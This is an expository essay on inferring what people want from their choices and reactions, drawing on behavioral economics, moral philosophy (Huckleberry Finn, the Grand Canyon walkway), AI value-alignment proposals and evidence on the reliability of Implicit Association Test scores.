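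Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, show why motives matter for welfare even when people are perfectly rational. Suppose two people always share, one because she enjoys giving and the other only to avoid feeling guilty. They make identical choices, but removing every opportunity to share would hurt the first and relieve the second.

Letting people choose their own options doesn't fully solve this. Kőszegi and Rabin describe someone who would be happier with no candy in reach but never has it removed, because that would mean admitting they are too weak to resist. A news reader might leave a "hide gossip" setting off for the same reason. An economist can assume that such people are rare, and may be right, but the choices themselves don't support the assumption.

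### Mistaken beliefs

Choices can also reveal mistakes if the observer adds an assumption. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, someone who has watched a fair coin land heads three times chooses a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. This choice costs them $2.50 on average. They make the opposite error after three tails, and they choose the better bet if they have seen no flips.

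If this person values money equally however the coin lands, they must believe that tails is "due" after a run of heads. This is the gambler's fallacy, and an observer who knows about it can make sense of other choices. Suppose that after three heads the person prefers

- four apples on heads and four oranges on tails, to
- five oranges on heads and five apples on tails.

They give up a piece of fruit to get oranges in the case they wrongly think is more likely. So they probably like oranges more than apples, and would say so if asked.

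This argument depends heavily on the assumption about money, because a person who simply enjoyed betting on a change would place the same bets. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this problem is general. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) call such tastes "wacky" and say that economists should prefer the theory that explains behavior in the most settings. They recommend using bets to measure a person's beliefs, comparing these with the true probabilities, and then building a theory of the error.

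The method can also uncover people's mistakes about themselves. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a 2002 experiment in which long-term heroin users put a price on a future dose of a substitute drug. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those craving one, although both were choosing for the same future situation. The method is most convincing when beliefs can be checked against a fact, such as the odds of a coin or what someone later chose. It is less clear what fact would show that spending an evening on gossip was a mistake.

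### Limited options and adaptive preferences

People can also have accurate beliefs but want very little because little has been available to them. Philosophers call such preferences *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Sen worried about a more serious version, in which people who have been poor or oppressed for years learn to want only what seems possible.

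Limited options are easier to correct for than adapted preferences, since an observer who knows which options were missing can allow for that. Adaptation changes the preference itself, so it affects stated judgments as well as choices. A woman who has come to terms with being kept out of school may not enroll when a school opens, and may sincerely say that she doesn't want to. Offering people new options would only partly test whether their preferences had adapted, because preferences can adapt to the new options too. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop in which people come to prefer what their surroundings offer and what they find easy to do, and in which behavior often comes before the preference it seems to express.

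Nearly all tastes are shaped by something, so a preference with such a history is not always suspect. Franklin and colleagues suggest also asking whether people accept how a preference was formed. They discuss one account on which learning to like something is acceptable but induced addiction is not, because addicted people do not properly understand why they have the preference. This test relies on people's judgments about their own preferences, and their choices may not show those judgments.

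### Warning signs

Beshears and colleagues list five conditions under which people's choices are especially likely to differ from their interests, mostly using evidence on savings and investment. They do not conclude that economists should ignore choices.

| Condition | How it misleads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | People put off changing a default, or take it as advice | At four firms, 25–43% of new employees joined a savings plan within six months if they had to sign up, and 86–96% if they had to opt out |
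| Complexity | People delay, avoid complicated options or misjudge them | Participation in savings plans was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on offer |
| Little experience | People get no feedback on bad choices | New credit card holders paid four times as much in fees as experienced ones |
| Marketing | Sellers influence what people choose | Funds tracking the same share index had fees that differed about tenfold |
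| Costs and benefits at different times | People plan one thing and do another | 70% of US smokers said they wanted to quit |

These signs suggest error but do not prove it. Some of the smokers may have told the surveyors what they thought they ought to say. But the savings evidence is hard to explain as considered choice, because more than half of a firm's new employees are unlikely to have interests that depend on which box was already ticked on the form.

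Several of the conditions are common online. When an app automatically plays the next video, it records a passive choice, and professional headline writers are a kind of marketer. Experience is a more mixed case, because a reader who has clicked on thousands of articles probably knows which ones are fun but has had little feedback on how ten years of reading them will affect him or her.

The paper suggests six ways of estimating people's real interests, to be used together because none is ideal:

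- Make people choose actively, with no default. In the savings plans, this produced enrollment between the two default rates, slightly closer to the higher one.
- Give more weight to the choices of experienced people.
- Average over many people, which cancels out random errors but not shared ones, such as overconfidence in an employer's shares.
- Give more weight to people with real expertise. A little education may not be enough, since a two-page survey explaining that employees were missing out on free money from their employer did not get them to enroll.
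- Model the errors explicitly and state which of the estimated preferences should count.
- Ask people.

Economists have traditionally dismissed self-reports. Beshears and colleagues agree that self-reports can't be taken at face value, but argue that a good model should explain both what people do and what they say. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of these planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Defaults strongly affect saving, so many of them probably meant what they said and never got around to saving more. Someone who looked only at their behavior would conclude instead that they were content with their savings.

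Self-reports can also indicate which choices to trust. People who chose cheap index funds were more confident in their decision than people who chose expensive ones, so a developer might reasonably give more weight to choices people say they are sure about.

### When choices reverse

Our news reader's problem may be timing. Suppose a serious article takes 4 units of effort this evening and brings 6 units of benefit tomorrow, while gossip counts as zero. The reader gives anything in the future half its weight. Beshears and colleagues use these numbers for an investment.

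- In the morning, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the article is worth ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = +1. The reader picks it for the evening.
- In the evening, the effort is immediate, so the article is worth ½ × 6 − 4 = −1. The reader clicks on gossip.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to judge welfare from conflicting choices. They separate the options from the *ancillary conditions*, such as timing or a default, which may influence a choice but which a planner would not treat as relevant to how good the options are. A person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y*, written *x* P\* *y*, if, across all the situations the economist accepts as evidence, they never choose *y* when *x* is also available.

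The rule can rank some options even when a person's choices are quite inconsistent. Suppose someone offered two options at a time picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*, but picks *a* when offered all three. Then *a* P\* *b* and *b* P\* *c*. The rule doesn't rank *a* against *c*, because the person has chosen each of them when the other was available.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that P\* never ranks options in a circle, given a choice from every finite set of options. It also never ranks an option above one the person picked from the same set in an accepted situation. Every other rule with this second property makes fewer distinctions. When choices are fully consistent, P\* gives the same ranking as ordinary revealed preference. The approach defines welfare by choice instead of treating choice as evidence of something else, a position Bernheim traces to the beginnings of revealed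 preference theory.

The drawback is that P\* often leaves options unranked. The reader sometimes chooses the article over gossip and sometimes gossip over the article, so neither ranks above the other. One could argue that the morning choice is better because temptation is far away, or that the evening choice is better because the reader properly feels what is at stake only then. Bernheim and Rangel say that "choice patterns alone" can't settle this. Letting the reader choose which choice should count doesn't help, because they would have to do so in advance, as far from temptation as they were in the morning. Looking for consistency doesn't help either, since any single choice is consistent with itself.

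The economist can get an answer only by excluding one of the two situations, which requires outside evidence. Bernheim and Rangel accept evidence that the person misunderstood their options. Americans in Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look the wrong way, and nobody infers that they wanted to be hit. If the reader believed in the evening that a ten-minute article would take an hour, the economist would have reason to exclude the evening click. If the reader forgets every morning how tired they will be by evening, the morning choice is suspect instead.

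The person's own explanation can count as evidence here if they say they overlooked or misunderstood something. Just saying "I wish I hadn't" does not obviously qualify, because people can regret a choice without having misunderstood anything. So stated judgments have a limited role in this theory. They can help exclude a choice, and the remaining choices then determine the ranking.

### Is there a rational self to recover?

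Many behavioral economists try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control, and treat that as the person's true preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Behavioral economists explain the shell in detail, but they assume that the agent inside has consistent preferences and offer no psychological account of it.

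One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had just been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so the difference looks irrational. But it isn't clear which figure is the mistake, and more attention or arithmetic wouldn't lead a student from one to the other.

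The same problem arises in a study where workers picked a snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack like a Mars bar over a healthy one like an apple if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The time of choosing seems a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week, but that doesn't show that they truly want the apple.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are easy to identify. If several companies sell the same electricity, a customer who accidentally picks an expensive tariff has made a mistake, because we can safely assume that they wanted to pay less. Tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of how the customer perceives them, but there is no such ranking for apples, mugs or news articles.

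This objection seems right about the mugs, but it doesn't rule out every attempt to correct choices. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purified preferences can be defined by structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of by a hidden process of reasoning. This definition doesn't need an inner agent, but it may still allow more than one answer, since a student could consistently value the mug at either price.

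People also often seem to regard their own inconsistency as a mistake. *When Choices Are Mistakes* reports an experiment in which participants said which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, and then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit the rule. They may have formed a consistent preference on the spot rather than had one all along. But the experiment suggests that pointing out a conflict and letting the person resolve it is a practical alternative to reconstructing their rational self.

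### Reasons to defer to choices anyway

The philosopher Daniel Hausman offers a more modest defense of using preferences. In a 2012 book he argued that satisfying a preference does not by itself make someone better off, but that preferences are evidence of welfare when people are well informed and choosing for their own benefit. People usually know more about their own lives than an official does, and have more reason to care. On this view clicks can be good evidence in some settings and poor in others, which fits the list of warning signs. Hausman supports purifying preferences to measure welfare but, as Infante and colleagues note, has serious reservations about using nudges as policy. Their reply to him, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), acknowledges that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticize.

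Another reason to defer to people's choices is that whoever would correct them may not be trustworthy. Beshears and colleagues would choose consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation", because powerful people can be arrogant or corrupt. They want governments to advise people only when different measures of people's interests agree, and to leave them free to ignore the advice. A company that decides what its users really want, and profits from the answer, deserves at least as much suspicion.

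Kőszegi and Rabin reply that economists who refuse to study mistakes aren't neutral either, because they still recommend policies on the assumption that people don't make any. Deferring to people's choices also gives no guidance when those choices depend on how the options are presented. Infante and colleagues discuss Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's example of a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director can't give them what they would have chosen anyway, because they have no settled preference before the food is laid out. An AI assistant that decides the order of stories on a news page has the same problem.

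In a discussion of Sugden's work, Thoma (2020) asks how welfare economics can remain antipaternalist if people choose differently in different contexts. Sugden's answer is to stop measuring welfare and instead value people's opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want. This is a good reason to leave the gossip available, but a much weaker reason to show more of it tomorrow, because a system can respect someone's click without treating it as a request for more.

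### What private choices leave out

Choices are a particularly poor guide to what people want for society. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, gives a simple proof. He writes a person's utility as

*u* = *f*(*v*(*c*), *P*)

where *c* is what the person chooses, *v*(*c*) is how good that is for them personally, and *P* is the distribution of choices and opportunities across the whole population. Utility rises with *v*, but the person may care about *P* as well. In a large population, one person's choice has practically no effect on *P*. Whatever they think about *P*, their best option is the one with the highest *v*.

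Someone who would give up $1,000 a year to live in a more equal country will still take the better-paid job, since turning it down would not make the country noticeably more equal. A selfish person would take the same job, so an economist who studied only their careers could not tell the two apart, even though they might vote differently. Likewise, a reader may want the public to be well informed and still click on gossip, because one click won't noticeably affect public debate.

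The result depends on people being rational in this narrow sense, and Manski notes that small donations to large charities are an awkward exception. But the result seems to describe much of everyday behavior. It also means that an AI system could predict everyone's private choices perfectly and still learn nothing about how people think it should treat others.

Manski therefore doubts that statistical analysis of observed choices will reveal much about social values. He thinks it is hard enough to learn from such data how people trade off work against leisure, even assuming they care only about themselves. He recommends *stated-choice* studies, in which researchers describe hypothetical situations and ask people what they would choose.

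The main advantage of asking people is that researchers can cover options that life doesn't offer. People can't choose between two national tax systems when they shop, but they can say which they would pick. Health economists already ask such questions to measure how bad people consider different illnesses, and occasionally to find out how much inequality in health they would accept. Beshears and colleagues point out that an economist can also ask a diner four hours before dinner how many courses they plan to eat, but can usually observe only what the diner orders at the table.

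People may not choose what they say they would, and their answers also depend on how fully the researcher describes the situation. For example, a person might reasonably want to know what a higher tax would fund before saying whether they would accept it. Manski first suggested in 1999 that researchers ask people how likely they would be to choose each option, so that respondents can express their uncertainty about whatever the question leaves out.

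## Which counts when reaction and judgment conflict

Better measurement could solve many of the problems described so far. But even if a developer knew exactly what options a person had, what they believed about them and how confident they were, the person's reaction and judgment could still conflict. The developer would then have to decide which should guide the system. Two examples that philosophers often discuss support opposite answers.

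### The glass walkway

In 2007 a glass walkway opened 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. Some visitors cling to the side and don't dare approach the transparent center. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, argues that the people who walk out fully believe the glass will hold, since otherwise they would never step onto it. But they also have what she calls an *alief*, an automatic response that combines an appearance (a cliff edge), a feeling (fear) and an impulse (to retreat).

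Gendler rules out several simpler explanations. The visitors aren't deceiving anyone, including themselves, because they readily say that the walkway is safe and would bet on it. Forgetting that it is safe doesn't explain their reaction either, since people hesitate to eat soup from a brand-new bedpan even while thinking about how clean it is. They also aren't guarding against a small risk. The psychologist Paul Rozin found that people throw darts much less accurately at photographs of people they like than at neutral faces, but they aren't relieved afterward to learn that their friends are unhurt.

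Visitors who feel afraid on a walkway may still want to be there, and the thrill may be what they came for. A system that treated their fear as their judgment would lead them off, which would be a mistake even if it measured the fear perfectly.

What someone believes isn't always so clear. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, argues that a person who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal, but often reacts as if they were not, is in between believing it and not believing it. This view seems more plausible for a lasting pattern of behavior than for a few minutes on glass. Many quick reactions also don't conflict with the person's judgment. Reis-Dennis and Yao (2021), in *‘I love women’*, give the example of a father who grimaces when his child skins her knee. His grimace expresses a concern he would happily admit to.

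### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a white boy from slave-owning Missouri who helps Jim escape from his owner, Miss Watson. As they approach free territory, Huck's conscience troubles him because he thinks he is helping to rob a woman who never harmed him. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. When two slave hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth but says "He's white." He concludes that he is weak and has done wrong.

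Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that Huck has several arguments for turning Jim in and only a feeling against it. An assistant that relied on Huck's stated judgment would therefore help recapture Jim, while one that relied on his sympathy would help Jim escape.

Bennett's darker example is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler considered mass murder a painful duty and wanted his men to carry it out without losing their human feelings. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician attributed to inner conflict, and these reactions were a better moral guide than his principles. But Bennett also describes a mother whose sick child screams at the sight of a doctor. If she gives in to her sympathy and keeps the doctor away, she may be doing wrong. A developer can't settle these cases by always trusting reactions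 or always trusting judgments.

### Responding to reasons without knowing it

Bennett thinks only a soft heart keeps Huck from betraying Jim. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, suggests that Huck may have learned something about Jim. On the raft he keeps noticing that Jim is much like him, with the same language and superstitions, and at one point he is surprised to find himself apologizing to Jim. He never thinks this through, but it makes him unable to betray Jim. If so, he acts for the reason that makes his action right, although he believes it is wrong. Philosophers call acting against one's own judgment *akrasia*, and Arpaly calls it *inverse akrasia* when the action is right. In *Unprincipled Virtue*, quoted in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), she similarly claims that someone can be more rational for ignoring their best judgment if that judgment is irrational enough.

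Whether a reaction should count depends on its cause. Arpaly says that Huck would deserve no praise if he had acted on a mere reflex, like the one that makes people favor animals with big eyes, because he would not have acted for a reason. This suggests a way to distinguish his sympathy from the fear on the walkway. His reluctance grew as he learned more about Jim, whereas the fear persists however much a visitor learns about the glass.

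Such responses need not be emotional. In the later paper *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly describes Ted, who thinks alcohol is immoral but buys his friend Clarissa a drink because it will help her talk about a crisis. He does it out of concern for her, perhaps without any strong feeling. A developer might be able to detect this concern from Ted's choice but not from his pulse.

Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, thinks both philosophers are too kind to Huck. Late in the novel, Huck and Tom Sawyer turn Jim's escape into a game. They hide a piece of brass in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and fill his cabin with rats that bite him. Huck shows no sympathy. Even on the raft, he feels sorry for the man who owns Jim's children but not for the children. Clarke infers that slavery had shaped Huck's sympathies as well as his principles.

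Clarke also points out that two explanations fit Huck's behavior up to his lie equally well. Huck may have recognized Jim as a full person, or he may have felt only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than most slaves. This is the problem of inferring goals from behavior again, and which explanation is true would affect how Huck treats the next runaway. Arpaly can reply, as she does in the later paper, that Huck's action has moral worth if he had the motives she describes. That is a fair defense of her theory, but a developer would need to know which motives Huck actually had.

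### Three ways to settle the conflict

#### Endorsement

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that what matters is which desires people want to act on. The university notes *Frankfurt's Theory* summarize his three examples. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. A willing addict is glad of the craving and would try to get it back if it faded. A "wanton" addict has no view about which desire to act on. According to endorsement views inspired by Frankfurt, a person's own desires are the ones they endorse.

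This works well on the walkway, since the visitor endorses the wish to cross and not the impulse to retreat. But Huck endorses the wish to turn Jim in and regards his sympathy as a weakness. Someone who holds an endorsement view can say that it only identifies which desire is Huck's own, not whether he should act on it. That seems right, but then a developer can't use endorsement alone to decide what a system should do to other people.

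*Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a rival family of views on which conduct can reveal what people truly care about, even if they don't endorse it or know about it. On these views, Huck can get credit for caring about Jim. But the walkway case requires a way to show that the visitor's fear doesn't also reveal what the visitor truly cares about. Arpaly's distinction between reasons and reflexes might provide one.

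#### Reflective equilibrium

In John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, people compare their general principles with their judgments about particular cases, and revise whichever seem less credible until the two fit together. Some versions also give weight to intuitive reactions, but neither reactions nor principles automatically take priority. Bennett recommends something similar when he says people should check their principles against their sympathies. One of his examples is the poet Wilfred Owen, whose experiences in the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into nearly a pacifist.

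Bennett thinks principle should sometimes override sympathy. For example, he thinks it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and that horror at particular incidents should not have changed a soldier's mind about that. He also values principles because they protect people from acting badly when they are angry or depressed and feel little sympathy.

This approach handles both cases better than endorsement does. The visitor's fear counts as weak evidence that the walkway is dangerous, and what they know about the glass outweighs it. Huck's sympathy counts as evidence against the principle that one person can own another.

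Someone has to do the revising, though, and Huck never considers changing his principles. He decides instead to give up on morality and do whatever "come handiest at the time". Deciding which reactions should count is also hard. Rawls suggested leaving out judgments that people make when upset or frightened, which would exclude the fear on the walkway but also Huck's reaction, since he was upset too. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) adds that irrelevant features of a situation can change people's moral intuitions, and that the intuitions of professional ethicists don't differ much from anyone else's.

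#### Idealization

A developer could instead defer to what the person would judge if they knew more and reasoned better. In the walkway example, this makes no difference because the visitor already knows the glass is safe.

It is less clear what a better-informed Huck would think. He might reject slavery if he knew more about the lives of enslaved people. But Clarke argues that Huck must already have heard the case against slavery, since abolitionists often crossed the river from Illinois to hand out pamphlets in Missouri. Himmler's physician told him how much suffering his plans involved, and Himmler agreed but went ahead. One could require the idealized person to be free of prejudice too, but then the result would depend largely on the developer's own moral views. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) similarly object that a person's preferences can't determine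 what counts as "full information", so someone has to supply a standard from outside. Economists who try to purify preferences have the same problem.

### Whose true self?

People sometimes defend implicit signals as more authentic than stated judgments. They argue that the late-night click shows who the news reader really is, and that the talk about serious news is a pose. Psychologists have studied how people judge who someone else really is.

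Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that participants were more likely to see someone's "true self" in behavior they considered morally good than in behavior they considered bad. In a second study, liberals and conservatives were each more inclined to see a person's true self in a change toward their own side's values.

Lee and Feldman repeated both studies with 803 Americans in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*. The table gives effect sizes as partial η², which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation in answers a factor explains once other factors are set aside.

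| Finding | Original effect | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Good changes reflect the true self more, choosing between "true" and "surface" self | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| The same, on a rating scale | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Observers' politics affect which changes reflect the true self | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The replication strongly supports the general pattern. The jump in the last row is harder to interpret, partly because Lee and Feldman used a different rating scale and let participants describe themselves as independents. The pattern may not hold everywhere. In the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *'True self' Journal Club*, the researcher Nina Strohminger accepts that nobody has shown it to be universal.

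Observers' morals affect more than what they say about someone's true self. According to *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014), whether people approve of what someone does also seems to affect what they think that person values, and even whether they think that person is happy. So if a developer hired people to label what users "really" want, the labels would probably reflect the labelers' morals as well as the users' wishes.

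These experiments weaken the argument from authenticity, though they don't show that people have no true self. Someone who calls a reaction authentic may mainly be expressing approval of it. Modern readers probably see the real Huck in his sympathy partly because they hate slavery, while his neighbors might have seen the real Huck in his decision to turn Jim in. The better argument for following his sympathy is that slavery is wrong, whichever impulse was more truly his.

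### Norms and reasons instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences of either kind are the wrong target. It proposes that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. One reason it gives is that the standard theory of rational choice has no criterion for which preferences are morally acceptable.

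This may also better describe what some raters already do. A rater who marks down a cruel joke may be applying a shared standard for how assistants should behave, while privately finding the joke funny. The laugh would then be an accurate sign of what the rater enjoys, but not of whether the joke meets that standard.

But shared standards can be terrible, and Huck's conscience reflected those of his town. Requiring everyone affected to agree would help here, because Jim would have a say. A majority vote is much weaker protection. Kim and colleagues give the example of Pennsylvania, where legislators voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny black men the vote. Like Gabriel, they hold that facts about behavior can't settle what anyone ought to do, and they say the same of surveys. They would therefore anchor AI systems to values such as honesty and fairness, though someone still has to choose and defend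 these.

Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent values in more detail. They object that a ranking of preferences doesn't record whether someone puts career before relationships out of ambition or under social pressure. Their proposed *thick models of value* would separate values, such as love and responsibility, from other influences on behavior, such as tastes, fads and addictions. The models would also record how values support each other, for example that someone wants to stay healthy to be there for their children. They would distinguish changes of mind that a person would endorse on reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation.

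In one of their examples, an assistant finds out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. It could similarly ask our news reader what the serious news is for. If the reader wants to vote sensibly, a weekly briefing might be enough, and they would not have to resist the gossip every evening.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Huck would be a hard test for these models. He can justify turning Jim in but not protecting him, so a system that looked for justifications might dismiss his sympathy as a passing mood. It could avoid this by recognizing friendship as a value. Edelman and colleagues suggest counting what most people would recognize as legitimate values, but most people in Huck's town thought it was legitimate to own slaves.

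### Being asked and being read

Even if a reaction is accurate and worth following, it matters how a system learns of it. People can refuse to answer a question, or lie. Huck saves Jim with a lie, but he hesitates first, and a device that measured his pulse or his delay might have exposed the lie. People have less control over what such a device reveals about them, which is one reason to restrict its use, as EU law already does for emotion recognition at work and in schools.

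A visitor on the walkway can also explain that they are terrified and having a wonderful time, whereas a heart monitor would detect only that their heart is racing. People can also retract what they say, which they can't do with a physical reaction such as a racing pulse. If Huck came to reject slavery, for example, he could take back what he said about Miss Watson's rights.

But if an assistant had asked Huck what to do about Jim, Huck would have said to turn him in. The assistant would have had to notice Huck's behavior to learn about his sympathy. It could then have asked what stopped him from telling the slave hunters the truth, as he had meant to. This would let Huck interpret his own reaction, and might start the reflection that he never manages alone. It might also fail, because in the novel Huck blames his own lack of courage.

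## What tests of implicit attitudes measure and predict

The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists have used since 1998, infers people's attitudes from how quickly they sort words and pictures. Timing Huck's hesitation would be a crude version of it. Researchers hoped the IAT would reveal attitudes that people hide or don't know they have, which is also a common hope for implicit signals in AI. They have argued for more than 25 years about whether it does, so there is unusually good evidence on how stable its scores are and what they predict.

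### From reaction times to a score

The best-known version of the test concerns race. Faces and words appear one at a time on a screen, and participants sort each one by pressing a left or right key. *On the Death of Implicit Association Tests (IATs)*, an editorial about the test's problems, describes the usual seven blocks.

| Block | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (practice) | White faces | Black faces |
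| 2 (practice) | Good words | Bad words |
| 3 and 4 | White faces and good words | Black faces and bad words |
| 5 (practice) | Black faces | White faces |
| 6 and 7 | Black faces and good words | White faces and bad words |

Sorting should be easier when participants associate the categories that share a key. Someone who associates White people with good things should therefore be faster in blocks 3 and 4 than in blocks 6 and 7. Researchers often give half the participants the second pairing first, so that practice doesn't favor either pairing.

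Suppose a participant takes 700 milliseconds on average with the first pairing and 850 with the second. The usual score, called *D*, divides this gap by the standard deviation of the participant's response times, which measures how much they vary. If that is 300 milliseconds,

*D* = (850 − 700) / 300 = 0.5.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes fast and slow people easier to compare, because slow people tend to have larger gaps. With a standard deviation of 450 milliseconds, the same gap would give a score of only 0.33. Scores run from −2 to 2, and zero means no difference between the pairings. Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take the test, used to call scores from 0.15 a weak bias, from 0.35 a moderate one and from 0.65 a strong one, so it would have labeled our participant's score a moderate bias in favor of White people.

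Psychologists call the IAT an *indirect measure*, because it doesn't ask people about their attitudes. Three other indirect measures appear in the studies below:

- The single-category IAT uses faces from only one group, such as Black people, and compares how easily participants sort them with good and with bad words.
- In evaluative priming, a face appears briefly before each word, and the score depends on whether it speeds up the sorting of good or bad words.
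- In the affect misattribution procedure, participants see a face and then judge whether an unfamiliar symbol is pleasant. Their feelings about the face may affect what they say about the symbol.

### What else affects the score

People can be slower with the second pairing for reasons that have little to do with their attitudes. Suppose two people both average 700 milliseconds with the first pairing and find the second equally confusing. One slows down to avoid mistakes and averages 850 milliseconds, while the other accepts a few mistakes and averages 760. If both have a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds, the careful person scores 0.5 and the hasty one 0.2.

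*New study challenges the core assumption...* (Dolan, 2026) reports an analysis of 109,000 test sessions on 39 topics. In that analysis, people's tendency to slow down and be cautious affected their scores more than their automatic associations did.

It is also doubtful that the test reveals anything unconscious. According to the editorial, people can predict their own scores very accurately, and much better than outside observers can. They can also fake their scores, for example by slowing down or making deliberate errors in one of the pairings. The editorial mentions "unintentionally revealed associations" as a better description than "unconscious attitudes", which seems fair for people who aren't trying to fake. Even then, the associations may not be the person's own. Dolan (2026) notes in *Direct self-reports outperform implicit bias tests in predicting race-related behavior* that some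 skeptics suspect the test picks up general cultural knowledge. Someone could link Black people with bad words because they have seen a lot of hostile news coverage, even if they don't agree with it.

If several tests measured the same hidden attitude, their scores should agree. But Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025), in *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures of Racial Threat Stereotypes*, note that earlier research often found poor agreement between the IAT and two tasks in which people identify weapons or decide whether to shoot. The three tasks differ in their instructions, pictures and time limits, so it is hard to tell which difference causes the poor agreement.

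*Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* (Pennington, Ploszajski and colleagues, 2023) compared race IAT scores with several other automatic social responses. In two experiments with 226 and 237 participants, the scores were practically unrelated to how much people imitated others' movements, how well they recognized emotions and how easily they took someone else's visual perspective. The scores did correlate with a self-report measure of sharing other people's positive feelings. The lack of correlation with the other tasks is weaker evidence against the IAT than it looks, because some of those tasks were unreliable. In the first experiment, the two halves of the imitation task correlated at only 0.16, so that task could hardly have correlated strongly with any other measure.

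### How steady one person's score is

The editorial cites a 2020 review in which different parts of the same IAT session agreed well (internal consistency of 0.80), but test-retest reliability was only 0.50. Test-retest reliability was higher for some topics, such as political attitudes (0.70).

The lower figure could mean that attitudes change from day to day or that the test measures them badly. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses*, tried to find out which parts of a person's performance persist. They used six datasets with a total of 2,036 people who took the race IAT twice, and fitted models that separate several influences on each answer. In one model, these are

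- the person's associations, such as White with good;
- their ability to work out which key is correct;
- their ability to override an association that points to the wrong key; and
- guessing.

The processes concerned with accuracy were fairly stable, but the evaluative associations, which the test is supposed to measure, were not. Elder and colleagues conclude that these associations either depend on context or are stable but hard to measure. Time alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because 1,240 participants took both tests in a single browser session. Together with the finding about caution, these results suggest that the more lasting part of a score may reflect how someone approaches a sorting task.

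A reliability of 0.50 has drastic consequences for individual scores. Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, explain the standard way to calculate them. The standard error of measurement is

SEm = SD × √(1 − *r*),

where *r* is the test-retest reliability and SD is the standard deviation of scores across people. (The standard deviation in the *D* formula describes one person's response times instead.) With an SD of 0.40 and *r* = 0.50, the SEm is 0.40 × √0.50 = 0.28. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about ±0.55.

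Our participant's 0.5 is therefore compatible with a true score anywhere from −0.05, which would mean practically no bias, to 1.05, which would mean a very strong one. Comparing two people is even harder because both scores contain errors. Their scores would have to differ by about 0.78 before we could be confident that the difference was more than noise, and the old cut-offs for "weak" and "strong" bias were only 0.5 apart.

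This formula assumes that the test measures everyone equally well. Cummins and Hussey avoid the assumption by repeatedly resampling each person's responses to see how much that person's score could vary. Across six indirect measures of attitudes to race, politics and the self, they found that precision varied but had substantial room for improvement. The test's supporters don't really dispute this. Cummins and Hussey cite a 2020 review acknowledging that no indirect measure was yet precise enough to diagnose individuals. Anthony Greenwald, who led the IAT's development, co-wrote that review. Project Implicit has also changed its feedback.

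Repeating the test makes the measurement more reliable. The editorial cites a reliability of 0.89 when researchers average several IATs from the same person. If one test has a reliability of 0.50, the standard formula implies that reaching 0.89 takes about eight tests. But people get better at faking with practice, and more of them drop out as the number of tests grows.

### Averages over many people

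Some psychologists think the test is better suited to measuring groups than individuals. In 2017, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg proposed the *bias of crowds*, the idea that scores mostly reflect the situations people are in. A person's associations change with what they have just seen or thought about, but the surroundings that prompt those associations change slowly. This would explain why the average scores of US states are much steadier than those of individuals. *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism* similarly treats implicit bias more as a reflection of a society's history and structures than as a personal trait.

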